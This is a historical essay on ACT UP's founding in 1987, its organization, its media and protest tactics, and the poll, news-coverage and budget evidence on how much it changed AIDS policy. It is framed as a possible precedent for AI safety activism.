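# ACT UP's disruptive AIDS protest and whether it is a precedent for AI safety activism

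## AIDS, drug testing and the founding of ACT UP

Gay men and lesbians in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in March 1987 to force a faster response to AIDS. Its members blockaded government buildings, interrupted officials and taught themselves enough medicine to argue with researchers. Within a few years, federal agencies had changed several rules on dying patients' access to experimental drugs. Participants and historians disagree about how much of that change the protests caused. This dispute matters to newer campaigners who want governments to slow, halt or regulate advanced artificial intelligence because they think it could cause a catastrophe. They might look to ACT UP as a model.

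### The epidemic by early 1987

HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus, spreads through sex, through blood and from mother to child. It destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate the immune system, usually over years in which the infected person feels well. AIDS, acquired immunodeficiency syndrome, is the late stage of HIV infection. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, defines AIDS in its *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* as a specific group of illnesses that indicate that HIV has severely damaged the immune system. People with AIDS die of infections and cancers that a healthy body would hold off. In the mid-1980s the most common of these was Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection. Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that marks the skin, was rarer but easier for strangers to see.

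Doctors in New York and California noticed the first cases in 1981, among previously healthy young gay men, according to NIAID (1995), the federal institute for infectious diseases. In 1982 the CDC settled on the name AIDS and listed four "risk factors". According to amfAR, a foundation for AIDS research, these were male homosexuality, intravenous drug use, Haitian origin and hemophilia A.

By 29 December 1986 the CDC had counted 29,003 AIDS cases and 16,301 known deaths, according to its *AIDS Weekly Surveillance Report* (1986). Two thirds of the adult patients were gay or bisexual men who were not known to inject drugs. Another 17 percent injected drugs, and a further 8 percent were gay or bisexual men who injected drugs. Nearly nine in ten patients were between 20 and 49 at diagnosis. A quarter were Black and 14 percent were Hispanic. Women made up 7 percent of the total, and more than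 half of them were Black. New York and California had over half of all cases. Greater New York City had 8,415, almost three times as many as the San Francisco area.

These counts were too low, probably most of all for drug users. Stoneburner, Des Jarlais and colleagues found in *A larger spectrum of severe HIV-1-related disease in intravenous drug users* that narcotics-related deaths in New York City rose from 492 in 1981 to 1,996 in 1986. AIDS accounted for 905 of the 1986 deaths, which leaves an increase of about 600 over 1981 that coincided with the epidemic but was missing from the AIDS statistics.

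Nearly everyone diagnosed with AIDS soon died. Of the 1,199 people diagnosed in the first half of 1983, at least 1,015 had died by the end of 1986. Lee and colleagues (2001), in a national analysis that *News and New Developments* summarizes, put median survival at 11 months for patients diagnosed in 1984. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) gives an average life expectancy of three years, which seems high given those figures, although survival did lengthen with each later year of diagnosis. Until AZT came on the market in March 1987, doctors had no approved drug against the virus itself and could only treat patients' infections one by one.

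Patients also had to live with stigma, a social disgrace attached to a group or a cause that leads other people to withhold sympathy. Neighbors who bring meals to a man with cancer but cross the street to avoid a man with AIDS are stigmatizing the second man. Some of the avoidance came from a fear of infection that the evidence did not support. The CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, an update from December 1986, reported that Americans aged 5 to 15 were 16 percent of the population and mixed with everyone else, yet accounted for only 62 cases. Of those children, 61 had a recognized source of infection, such as a transfusion or an infected mother. If the virus had spread by touch or food, many more children in this age group would have been ill.

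### Washington's response and the first AIDS groups

PBS attributes the militancy of the late 1980s to the Reagan and Bush administrations' failure to address the epidemic, as most activists did at the time. The record of the federal agencies under Ronald Reagan is more mixed. The CDC had tracked the disease from its first months. French scientists and scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and runs most federal medical research, had identified the virus by 1984, and a blood test followed in 1985. Reagan's Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, published a blunt report in October 1986 that recommended condoms and early sex education. But Reagan gave no major speech on AIDS until the end of May 1987, and he repeatedly asked Congress for less AIDS money than it then approved.

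The terms "salience" and "official priority" help distinguish such complaints. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds or in the news, whatever remedy they favor. A hurricane that leads every broadcast for a week has high salience. Official priority is the money, staff, rules and time that officials give an issue. A bridge that inspectors check every month has official priority even if voters never think about it. An issue can have much of one and little of the other, so a protest that gets news coverage has not necessarily changed a budget.

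At first, gay communities looked after their own sick. Six men in New York, including the playwright and screenwriter Larry Kramer, started Gay Men's Health Crisis (GMHC), which Roth's *Anti-AIDS Activism in the 1980s and 1990s* dates to 1981. The San Francisco AIDS Foundation's forerunner and the telephone hotline that became AIDS Project Los Angeles both followed in 1982. GMHC assigned volunteer "buddies" to patients, and smaller groups cooked for them or walked their dogs. Sarah Schulman, an ACT UP member who became its historian, told Ordower in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization* that the aim was to provide something like a family, because many patients' own families had turned them away. The AIDS Action Council, which service groups set up in 1984, lobbied Congress for money.

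Kramer wanted something angrier. In March 1983 the *New York Native*, a gay newspaper, printed his essay "1,112 and Counting", titled after the number of cases then on record. Gay in the 80s' *1983. HIV/AIDS* (2015) calls it in effect the first angry voice about official inaction. Kramer said in the essay that his views were not GMHC's. He left the board that year, and his accounts of why differ a little. He told amfAR's *Awards of Courage* that the others forced him out. In the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Larry Kramer* (2004), he recalled threatening to quit unless he could go to a meeting with the mayor, and being astonished when the board let him quit. He complained that GMHC had turned into the Red Cross, with job descriptions and approvals for everything, and that it refused to picket or criticize anyone. GMHC had some reason to be cautious, since it was a tax-exempt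 charity that depended on the good will of donors and city officials to care for people who had nobody else.

### How a drug reached patients

In the 1980s, a company needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug in people, and again to sell it. The FDA judged the evidence that companies and researchers submitted. It did not invent drugs and seldom tested them itself.

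The company began with cells and animals. It then filed an application for an "investigational new drug", with the chemistry, the animal results and a plan for the first trial in people. If the FDA raised no objection within 30 days, and if an ethics board at the hospital agreed, the trial could start. Three phases followed:

- Phase 1 gave the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and the commonest side effects.
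- Phase 2 gave it to as many as a few hundred patients with the disease, for a first sign of whether it worked.
- Phase 3 enrolled several hundred to several thousand patients, to confirm the benefit and to catch rarer harms.

Afterwards the company submitted all its data, and the agency's physicians, chemists and statisticians reviewed it, often for two years or more, before the FDA approved the drug, refused it or asked for further trials. Congress had set the standard they applied in a 1962 law, passed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. The law required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe.

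In most such studies, patients were randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo, an inert look-alike, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they had. Bacchetti, Osmond and colleagues, in *Survival with AIDS in New York*, noted that reported survival in New York City was substantially higher than in their own studies of San Francisco patients. A researcher who gave a useless drug to New Yorkers and compared them with untreated San Franciscans would therefore have wrongly concluded that it worked. Researchers insisted on random assignment within one trial because it prevents this error, leaving only chance and the drug itself to account for differences between the groups.

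A controlled trial produced an answer only once one group had done visibly worse than the other, which for people with AIDS could mean dying. Many trials also barred participants from taking other medicines that might blur the result, and excluded whole categories of patients. Schulman told Ordower that women with AIDS were shut out because drug companies feared another thalidomide, and she called this a corporate matter, not a government one. That understates the government's role, since FDA guidance issued in 1977 had advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of most early trials.

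According to WETA, the FDA took ten years to approve a drug. That figure makes sense only if it covers the whole process from laboratory to pharmacy, most of which the company spent on its own tests. Activists who accused the FDA of killing patients by delay were blaming the agency for time it did not directly control, though its rules determined how much a company had to prove. Their moral argument did not depend on the FDA's exact share of the delay. A patient with a year or two to live could not wait for phase 3, and some, WETA reports, would gladly have risked blindness for a treatment that might save them. Kramer asked in the *New York Times* why the agency withheld drugs from people so eager to take part in the experiment. Defenders of the rules replied that desperate people will take almost anything, and that a toxic drug could deprive them of the months they had left.

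### The speech and the first meetings

On 10 March 1987 Kramer spoke at the Lesbian and Gay Community Services Center in Manhattan. One guest later wrote for Schneps Media that Kramer had telephoned everyone he knew, ordered them to be there and hung up. About 300 people came, including members of the Silence=Death project, a collective with a poster of that name, and of earlier protest groups such as the Lavender Hill Mob.

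Kramer asked everyone on one side of the room to stand and told them that at the current rate they could be dead in less than five years. According to Fabj and Sobnosky, he had just returned from Houston, where he had met Peter Mansell, the head of a hospital for people with AIDS, and he described the problems Mansell had run into. PBS reports that he demanded that gay people make themselves far more visible and press the FDA to test and approve drugs faster. Two days later some 300 people met again and founded ACT UP. Within a month, 200 people were coming to the weekly meetings. The Nation's *ACT UP at 20* describes them as a mix of gay men, lesbians, recovering addicts with AIDS and newly diagnosed people, a great many of them in their twenties. ACT UP held its first demonstration on Wall Street before the end of March.

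AIDS protest predated ACT UP. Mobilization Against AIDS had staged monthly street demonstrations in San Francisco since the autumn of 1984, according to Gay Sonoma's *Claiming our power in the HIV-AIDS epidemic*, and Roth stresses that ACT UP was not the first group of its kind. But it started with far more people than a small group of veteran activists could supply. Schulman attributes this to *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the June 1986 ruling in which the Supreme Court let states keep their laws against sodomy. The ruling came in the middle of mass death, and angry marches without permits followed in New York and Washington. Schulman says there would have been no ACT UP without it. The timing fits, but such a strong claim is hard to test, and Kramer's own recollections of the founding focus on dying friends and on Catholics who had marched on the state legislature. Roth describes a slower change,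 in which a community's pride in caring for its own turned over several years into rage at the government and at the backlash against gay people. The ruling could have sped up that change without being essential to it.

### How the group worked

Kramer had watched GMHC acquire a board and job descriptions, and he was determined that the new organization should have as little structure as possible. He later called it "democratic to a fault". It centered on an open meeting every Monday night, which grew to between 300 and 700 people. Anyone could attend, speak and vote, and the majority decided. Every proposal had to be for direct action to end the AIDS crisis, meaning protest that disrupts a target itself, for instance by a blockade or an occupation, instead of only petitioning it. Members who disliked a project stayed out of it and let the others proceed. When some members wanted to give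 clean needles to drug users, which was illegal and which many in the room opposed, they went ahead and did it.

Committees did the continuing work. Anyone could join one, and each sent a representative to a coordinating committee that carried out the Monday meeting's decisions. ACT UP also had affinity groups, teams of 10 to 15 people who met in private homes and planned their own part of a demonstration. These groups existed partly for secrecy, because members suspected that the police had infiltrated the open meeting. Schulman says that government files she later obtained showed more infiltration than they had feared. An affinity group could plan an illegal act without a public vote and still count on the organization's lawyers. Friendship was another reason for the groups, and some organized nursing shifts when a member fell ill.

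Schulman thinks ACT UP succeeded because it did not require consensus, which allowed many campaigns to run at the same time. She does not compare it with similar groups that did seek consensus, so her view is the informed judgment of a participant. She also describes problems with the arrangement. Men who were meeting officials and drug companies did not always tell the other members, and the women had to fight for two years to get their own meeting with Anthony Fauci, who led AIDS research at the NIH.

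The members brought unusual skills. Michelangelo Signorile had worked in celebrity journalism and Ann Northrop at CBS, and both knew what an editor would print or broadcast. Lawyers defended arrested members for free. Schulman credits one of them, Lori Cohen, with 10,000 cases, a figure that is unlikely to be exact because it would mean more than four a day for six years. Kramer brought a producer's sense of spectacle and the manners and connections of a Yale graduate. The most consequential recruit may have been Iris Long, a chemist with no connection to gay politics. According to Kramer's interview with the ACT UP Oral History Project, she told the men after a few meetings that they knew nothing and offered to teach them. The small group she taught grew into the Treatment and Data Committee, and a few years later an executive at the drug company Bristol-Myers mistook one of its members,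 Mark Harrington, for a doctor.

ACT UP raised money from donations and by selling T-shirts, buttons and posters, but the unpaid professional work it received was probably worth more. A poorer constituency, such as the drug users who made up a sixth of the patients, could not easily have gathered the same combination of money and professional help. ACT UP also never needed a large share of the gay population. Kramer guessed that at its peak it had about 10,000 people across all its chapters nationwide.

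### Radicals and moderates

ACT UP protested in the streets while GMHC kept running its services, which gave the AIDS movement what sociologists call a radical flank. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's radicals on its moderates. It is positive if the moderates gain support or access and negative if they lose it. For example, if a landlord has ignored a polite tenants' association for years but invites it to talks after other tenants begin a rent strike, the effect is positive.

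Herbert Haines named the idea and first tested it systematically in a 1984 study of outside funding for Black organizations. He found that funding for the movement as a whole, and for the moderates in particular, had grown as militancy grew, although many commentators believed that militants had provoked a white backlash that hurt everyone. He concluded that the radicals had caused the increase, as the University of Wisconsin's *Organizational Issues* (2014) summarizes his work for students. His 1988 book followed seven organizations, from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical. After 1965 the income of the two most radical groups fell while the moderates prospered, so the radicals seem to have increased the moderates' funding while losing their own.

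The evidence for this finding is weaker than its reputation suggests. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, noted that 46 percent of the income data in the book were estimated or missing, and that the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, whose threat to white Americans is central to the argument, were not among the seven groups studied. The same years also brought televised police violence, landmark laws and a growing economy, any of which could have increased donations. Income is also only one kind of gain, since a moderate group can raise more money while officials continue to ignore it.

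Who counts as a radical also depends on the audience. *Radical Flank Effects*, a later encyclopedia entry by Haines, classifies a group by how far outsiders see its goals, language and tactics as legitimate, so the same organization can move between radical and moderate without changing its conduct. The NAACP, the oldest of the large civil rights organizations, once looked radical to many of the white Americans who later gave it money.

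## How much attention AIDS already had

When ACT UP first met in March 1987, almost every American adult had heard of AIDS, and the large newspapers and television networks were running more stories about it than ever. The epidemic was therefore already visible before ACT UP began protesting. Americans feared the disease, and Congress was rapidly increasing its spending on it. But many people blamed the patients, and federal rules did little for those already ill.

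### What Americans knew and feared

Singer, Rogers and Corcoran (1987), in *A Report*, collected the questions pollsters had asked about AIDS up to November 1986, four months before ACT UP was founded. In June 1983, 77 percent of adults told Gallup they had heard or read about the disease. By August 1986 the Roper Organization put the figure at 99 percent. Most of them must have learned of it from the news, because only 3 percent said in 1983 that they knew someone with AIDS, and 6 percent did in late 1986. In December 1985 the Los Angeles Times asked people which of eight news topics they had followed most closely. A quarter chose AIDS, more than chose hijackings, the budget deficit or any other topic, and 72 percent had come across at least three AIDS stories in the past week.

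In October 1987, 68 percent of respondents to a Gallup poll named AIDS as the country's most urgent health problem, according to Gallup's *“Access” Gains as Top Perceived U.S. Health Problem* (2007). The interviewers offered no list of answers, so the responses show what came to mind unprompted, which is close to salience.

ACT UP was seven months old by then, but most of the rise in public concern came too early for the group to have caused it. Three communication researchers, who gathered 110 national polls for a study of how AIDS became a public issue, found that 31 percent of respondents called it the most important health problem in late 1985 and 33 percent in late 1986. The figure had reached 70 percent by April 1987, when ACT UP was a few weeks old and had barely begun to demonstrate.

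Public attention to AIDS then declined during ACT UP's most active years. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a charity that studies health policy, charted later answers to the "most urgent" question. The share naming AIDS fell from 49 percent in January 1990 to 44 percent in November 1995 and 17 percent in June 2002. Other worries displaced it, and Gallup found that the share naming the cost of health care or access to it rose from 1 percent in 1987 to 38 percent in 2000.

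AIDS also ranked lower when pollsters asked about more than health. In its December 1985 poll, the Los Angeles Times asked for the most important problem facing the country and accepted up to two answers. Only 8 percent mentioned AIDS, compared with 30 percent for government spending and 26 percent for crime. The poll came before the jump of early 1987, but it suggests that a disease could be the top health worry without becoming an issue on which many people would judge a president.

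### Newspapers and television

The Kaiser Family Foundation and the polling firm Princeton Survey Research Associates also measured AIDS coverage from 1981 to 2002 in seven American newspapers and on the evening newscasts of the three main networks. A story qualified if at least half of it dealt with AIDS, or if a third of it and the headline did. The researchers selected every qualifying story from 1981 to 1984. From 1985 on, they took every third broadcast story. They took every seventh newspaper story from 1985 to 2000 and every one from 2001 and 2002. They weighted the 1985 to 2000 sample to restore the full total. They read more than 9,000 stories and estimated that the ten outlets had carried over 41,000.

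The yearly total peaked at over 5,000 in 1987 and fell to fewer than 1,000 in 2002, with brief revivals such as the one in 1991, when the basketball player Magic Johnson announced that he had HIV. The decline began about six years before the number of new AIDS cases started to drop. Some of the rise before 1987 comes from adding newspapers to the count, because searchable archives began only in 1983 for the *Miami Herald* and in 1985 for the *Los Angeles Times*. The total fell after 1987 even though *USA Today* was added in 1989, when its searchable archive began.

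Stories about AIDS activism, a category that explicitly included ACT UP, made up 2 percent of the total, or roughly 800 stories in 22 years, and at most 4 percent in any year. By comparison, 8 percent of the stories in 1987 were about the Reagan administration's response, and 16 percent in 1992 were about Magic Johnson. ACT UP may have slowed the decline in coverage, but it did not reverse it.

These figures probably understate the attention that protesters won. If a demonstration led a newspaper to write about the price of AZT, coders could reasonably have filed the story under AZT. The fall in coverage also looks larger because the later study left out stories that mentioned AIDS only in passing. Kaiser Family Foundation's *Covering the Epidemic* (1996), which examined 34 selected weeks from 1985 to 1996, included them. In 1987, 69 percent of stories that mentioned AIDS were mainly about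 it. By 1994 only 30 percent were, because reporters increasingly brought it up alongside crime, drug abuse or homelessness.

### Why the coverage came late

The three communication researchers examined a shorter period in more detail, the 91 months from June 1981 through December 1988. They studied agenda-setting, the process by which an issue gains or loses importance relative to other issues. They counted 6,694 AIDS stories in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the three network newscasts.

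These six outlets ran a total of 59 stories in the first 23 months. Coverage first jumped in May 1983, after a medical journal publicized an editorial in which Anthony Fauci mistakenly suggested that routine household contact might spread the disease. This implied that anyone could be at risk, and coverage rose to about 24 stories a month.

A much larger increase began in July 1985. The six outlets had averaged 14 stories a month until then and averaged 143 afterwards. In late July the film star Rock Hudson disclosed that he had AIDS, and in August a dispute began in Indiana over whether Ryan White, a 13-year-old with the disease, could go to school. The researchers counted 74 stories about Hudson and 117 about White, together only about 3 percent of the coverage they studied. They concluded that the two cases mattered mainly by changing how journalists understood AIDS. Editors had treated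 it as a story about science and gay men, and now saw that it could concern people their audience admired or resembled.

The third jump came in February 1987, when a federal health official recommended blood tests for everyone who entered a hospital or applied for a marriage license. Arguments over privacy, insurance, sex education and condom advertising followed. The average number of stories per month rose from 112 to 168. The jump came a month before Kramer's speech and is the most likely reason the share of Americans who ranked AIDS as the top health problem doubled by April.

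Heavy coverage took four years to arrive. Scientists announced in December 1982 that AIDS could spread through the blood supply, and in January 1983 that heterosexual contact could transmit it. Neither announcement set off sustained coverage, and neither did the discovery of the virus or the first blood test. The researchers blame the lack of a lead from the White House and the *New York Times*, which usually show other journalists what matters. Reagan avoided the subject. The *Times* did not put AIDS on its front page until 25 May 1983, a year after the *Los Angeles Times*, and for years it refused to print the word "gay" outside quotations.

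Their evidence on whether other outlets waited for the *Times* to lead is mixed. Before 1987, changes in the other five outlets' coverage predicted changes in the *Times*'s somewhat better than the reverse. A plainer explanation, which the researchers also give, is that editors saw little news value in a disease that was killing gay men until they thought middle-class readers could catch it. Kramer and his friends had good reason to feel ignored before 1985, even though AIDS was a leading news story by the time they founded ACT UP.

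### News coverage and federal money

The researchers next tried to establish whether news coverage raised federal spending. Besides the stories, they followed four other monthly series:

- the "science agenda", the number of articles on AIDS in four scientific and medical journals
- the "polling agenda", the number of questions pollsters asked about AIDS
- the "policy agenda", federal money for AIDS research, education and testing
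- the number of AIDS cases that doctors and health departments reported.

They also wanted to track public opinion, but pollsters asked nothing about AIDS for 22 months between August 1983 and June 1985, and the frequency of polling is a poor substitute for people's answers.

They used a test named after the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if adding its past values improves a forecast based on the other's past values. For example, science Granger-causes news coverage if the number of recent journal articles improves a forecast of this month's coverage based on last month's. This does not show that one caused the other, because a third event could have driven both.

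Over the whole period, past news coverage explained about 10 percent of the month-to-month variation in coverage. Journal articles, poll questions and case numbers together explained another 47 percent. The relationship between coverage and case numbers was mostly negative, which the researchers read as a sign that reporters lagged behind the epidemic. News coverage explained only an extra 0.5 percent of the variation in federal funding, which could easily be chance.

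The result changed when they analyzed each phase separately. From February 1987 to December 1988, news coverage explained an extra 6.4 percent of the variation in funding, with a three-month delay, and journal articles explained an extra 7.4 percent, with a one-month delay. Both results were statistically significant. The researchers concluded that journalists and scientists had influenced policy in this last phase, which covers ACT UP's first 22 months.

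Both the early null result and the later positive one are weak evidence. Congress appropriates money by the year, and the researchers divided each year's total by twelve to get monthly figures. The resulting series stayed flat for a year at a time and then jumped, so its past values explained 98 percent of its variation and left almost nothing for news coverage to explain. The last phase contained only 23 months and two such jumps, too few to establish a three-month delay. The researchers also did not measure protest, so their statistics cannot separate ACT UP's influence from that of the publicity around it.

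The annual budgets are easier to interpret. *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (Johnson 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, covers the health department's "discretionary" AIDS money, which Congress sets each year and which pays for research and prevention, among other things. *Trends in U.S. Government Funding for HIV/AIDS* (Summers and Kates 2004) also includes other departments and "entitlement" programs, such as Medicaid, the health insurance for people with low incomes. Entitlement spending grows automatically as more people qualify. Each fiscal year starts the previous October, so fiscal 1987 was almost half over when ACT UP began.

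| Fiscal year | Health department, discretionary ($ million) | Change from previous year | All federal AIDS spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 5.6 | from 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| 1983 | 28.7 | +417% | under 0.1 |
| 1984 | 61.5 | +114% | 0.1 |
| 1985 | 108.6 | +77% | 0.2 |
| 1986 | 233.8 | +115% | 0.5 |
| **1987 (ACT UP begins in March)** | 502.5 | +115% | 0.9 |
| 1988 | 962.0 | +94% | 1.6 |
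| 1989 | 1,304.0 | +36% | 2.3 |
| 1990 | 1,592.8 | +22% | 3.1 |
| 1991 | 1,891.2 | +19% | 3.9 |
| 1992 | 1,963.4 | +4% | 4.5 |

The year of ACT UP's founding does not stand out in the growth rates of AIDS funding. Discretionary funding more than doubled in fiscal 1986 and again in fiscal 1987, and Congress had approved most of the 1987 money before the group existed. The largest increase in dollars, about $460 million, came in fiscal 1988, the first full budget year after the founding. That increase could be evidence of ACT UP's influence, but the growth rate was slightly lower than in the previous two years, and Congress set the budget when public alarm was at its height.

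The slower growth after 1988 does not show that the protests failed, either. No budget can double every year for long, and growth might have slowed sooner without the protests. At most, the table shows that ACT UP did not start the rise in AIDS spending.

It also shows that the official priority of AIDS, measured in money, was rising steeply by 1987. But the totals do not measure how much officials did for people who were already ill, and some of the rules suggest that they did little. Medicare, the federal insurance for elderly and disabled people, made disabled applicants wait 29 months after officials had recognized their disability. Johnson notes that few people with AIDS survived the wait in the early years. Medicaid had no such delay, but patients had to be poor or to spend their savings on care until they were. Congress did not pass the Ryan White CARE Act, which became the largest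 discretionary program for AIDS care, until August 1990. In early 1987, the drug-testing rules also made no general allowance for patients who would die before a trial ended.

### Fear without much sympathy

Public fear of AIDS did not necessarily help patients, because frightened people often wanted protection from them. In October 1987, when 68 percent called AIDS the most urgent health problem, Gallup also asked whether it was generally people's own fault if they got the disease. Of the 1,569 adults interviewed face to face, 51 percent agreed and 44 percent disagreed, according to KFF (formerly the Kaiser Family Foundation).

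Gallup's *Fear and Anxiety During the 1980s AIDS Crisis* reports that in 1987 and 1988, 43 to 44 percent of Americans thought AIDS might be God's punishment for immoral sexual behavior. Sixty percent wanted people with AIDS to carry a card identifying them as infected. A third would have let employers dismiss them, and 21 percent would have isolated them from the rest of society. Yet 78 percent agreed that people with AIDS deserved compassion. If Gallup put the compassion and card questions to the same people, at least 38 percent must have agreed with both.

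The exact level of support for isolation is uncertain because answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked in September 1985 about putting people with AIDS "into quarantine in special places", 28 percent agreed. Three months later, the *Los Angeles Times* asked about adding AIDS to the list of diseases that require quarantine, and 51 percent were in favor. Singer and colleagues saw no clear trend in support for quarantine up to late 1986. Opinion on schools softened a little. The share of people who said they would fight to have a child with AIDS removed from their own child's school fell from 17 to 10 percent between August 1985 and November 1986.

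People in New York, where ACT UP would start, were harsher toward people with AIDS than Americans as a whole. When ABC asked New Yorkers the same questions in September 1985, 42 percent favored quarantine. Two thirds wanted public schools to take employees with AIDS off the job, compared with 47 percent nationally. The sample was only 505 people, and parents in Queens were boycotting a school over a child with AIDS at the time, which may have inflated the numbers. Still, New Yorkers were clearly not sympathetic, even though 16 percent of them knew someone who had contracted AIDS, compared with 6 percent of Americans.

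The Los Angeles Times asked the same questions in three polls, the last of them in ACT UP's third year. The newspaper's *AIDS Fears Ease While Views Harden* reports that the share of Americans who feared AIDS more than any other disease rose from 12 percent in December 1985 to 30 percent in July 1987, then fell to 19 percent in July 1989. Support for more federal spending also rose, from 32 to 46 percent, then fell to 25 percent. Part of that drop is understandable, since spending had more than doubled in the meantime and 47 percent now thought the amount was right. But 39 percent also believed that AIDS research was taking money from other important research.

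Support for compulsory measures grew while fear declined. In 1987 Americans were almost evenly divided over whether HIV tests for high-risk groups should be mandatory or voluntary. Two years later nearly 60 percent preferred mandatory tests, and 77 percent wanted health officials to trace the sexual partners of infected people. White and older respondents accounted for most of the decline in fear. Seventy percent of Black respondents were still concerned about AIDS as a threat to their own health, compared with 37 percent of all respondents.

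These polls make it hard to argue that ACT UP won by persuading the general public to demand more. By the summer of 1989, fewer Americans wanted additional AIDS spending than before the group existed. If the protests worked, it was probably by influencing a smaller audience, such as officials, researchers and drug companies.

### What protest could still change

ACT UP had room to change which parts of the AIDS story journalists covered. The communication researchers sorted their 6,694 stories into 13 subjects. Government policy led with 1,812 stories, followed by biomedical research with 1,306. Children with AIDS and discrimination against patients received 361 each. None of the 13 subjects was access to experimental drugs. The Kaiser Family Foundation used finer categories, and it classed 5 percent of stories from 1987 to 1990 as mainly about research on drugs and treatments and 6 percent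 as mainly about treatment itself. Prevention accounted for 14 percent and testing for the virus another 8 percent, which means much of the coverage was about how healthy people could avoid infection.

The researchers also noticed that as one subject faded, another usually replaced it. They thought this kept AIDS in the news for years, when most issues disappear within weeks. Their classification was rough, since the five coders agreed on only 67 percent of a test sample. But if they were right, reporters covering AIDS constantly needed new angles, and a group that could explain why a particular drug was unavailable could supply one.

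Blame was also open to dispute. Half the country held patients responsible for their illness, but about two thirds of people told pollsters in early 1987 that the government was not providing enough money for AIDS. Someone could think a patient had been reckless and still think the FDA was too slow. ACT UP could therefore try to shift the argument from how people had caught the virus to what officials were doing while patients died, without having to convince the public that patients were innocent.

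Patients were seldom the main voices in news coverage of AIDS. In typical weeks of 1989, scientists and doctors were the main figures in 29 percent of the stories that the Kaiser Family Foundation examined. Gay and bisexual men were the majority of patients in 1986, yet from that year on gay men were the focus of no more than 5 percent of stories in any year. Over the whole period, television showed health professionals in 20 percent of its AIDS reports and gay men in 3 percent. Some editors may have avoided focusing on gay men so as not to add to the stigma, and many stories covered everyone who had the virus.

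Total story counts are a blunt way to look for changes of this sort. They give a front-page report and a short item on page 20 the same weight. The samples also left out the gay press, local television and medical newsletters, which some of ACT UP's members and targets followed closely. Most importantly, yearly totals don't show who read a story and acted on it. A single week of bad press could lead the FDA commissioner to change a rule but barely affect a yearly total of thousands of AIDS stories.

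## How ACT UP planned its protests and won news coverage

Members of ACT UP learned to aim a protest at two small groups: the officials or executives who could grant a demand, and the journalists whose reports might embarrass them into granting it. Ann Northrop, the former CBS producer who trained members to deal with reporters, describes the routine in The Advocate's *Ann Northrop*. Members researched a problem, agreed on a position and asked the people in charge for a change, and they demonstrated only if those people refused.

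The lawyer David Barr, an early member, recalls in Michigan Public's *How To Demand A Medical Breakthrough* that ACT UP's first demonstrations were a release of anger, and that members realized only afterwards that they had found a useful tactic. Northrop joined in February 1988, so her account fits the later protests better than those of 1987.

### From a grievance to a demonstration

ACT UP held its first protest on Wall Street on 24 March 1987, twelve days after its founding meeting. Peace News' *Case study* describes the protest as an attack on the FDA and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome for colluding over the price of AZT. The FDA could approve drugs and Burroughs Wellcome could lower its prices, while stockbrokers could do neither. But Wall Street was close to the newsrooms, and any viewer would understand it as a symbol of drug profits. ACT UP later protested at the institutions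 themselves, including the FDA's headquarters in October 1988.

The demands also varied in how specific they were. In their leaflet, the protesters told the FDA to release several named experimental drugs. An official could agree or refuse, and a reporter could check what the official had decided. The protesters also wanted a coordinated and compassionate national policy on AIDS, which no single official could deliver.

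Members had to know the subject because a reporter might approach any of them. Northrop warned them that journalists at a demonstration had only one question, "Why are you here?", and did not know the issue. She taught members to flatter reporters, find out whom else they were interviewing and suggest other people to call. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The HIV/AIDS Epidemic and Public Broadcasting* quotes her saying in a documentary, "We communicate through the media, not to the media." She cared less about getting quoted than about whether the reporter understood the story the way ACT UP did.

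The Los Angeles Times (1989) report on ACT UP's March 1989 protest outside New York's City Hall included both a criticism of policy and a reason to care about it. It quoted Michelangelo Signorile of the group's media committee, who wanted the city to spend its AIDS money "more intelligently". It also quoted a patient whose doctor had told him not to get sick because there was no bed for him.

Most members had never broken the law on purpose, so ACT UP trained them in civil disobedience. Northrop told Making Gay History that her trainers had warned of a long wait in jail, and that she took two peanut butter sandwiches and a book to her first arrest. The training also helped keep people to the plan, since a protester who hit back at a policeman would have faced a serious charge and drawn the news coverage to himself. Even so, one member began shouting at St Patrick's Cathedral in December 1989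 during what was supposed to be a dignified protest.

Members chose to be arrested partly because arrests made news. On the first anniversary of the Wall Street protest, about 500 people returned and blocked morning traffic. They stretched a red ribbon across Broadway and chanted that they were dying of red tape. Police arrested 111 of them, and the Los Angeles Times put the number in its headline, *111 Arrested During Protest Against AIDS Drug Delays*. By 1990, ACT UP was publicizing arrests in advance. In its press kit for an AIDS conference in San Francisco, the group promised that members would dare the police to arrest them, and the police arrested 146 in three days, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

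The press did not always portray the protesters as they wanted. Peter Staley, a bond trader with an early form of AIDS, sat down in the street at the second Wall Street protest, and a local television crew asked him why he was there. He told amfAR that the station captioned him "Peter Staley, AIDS victim" that night. Vito Russo, another member, complained that journalists were interested in him only while he was willing to be a helpless victim.

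Staley explains in #MEAction's *The Inside/Outside Strategy* that demonstrations got activists meetings with officials, who hoped a meeting would prevent another protest. He found civil servants easier to shame than politicians, since many of them cared about their work and were upset to hear that they were doing it badly. A politician whose voters disliked gay people could not be shamed this way. Staley regarded civil disobedience as a tactic to use after easier ones had failed, and he advised against using it just because it made good television. He also admits that some of ACT UP's proposals in its first two years were uneducated and unrealistic.

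### Posters, banners and Gran Fury

A television report might show a demonstration for ten seconds while a reporter talked over it. Posters and banners let viewers read the protesters' own words during that footage.

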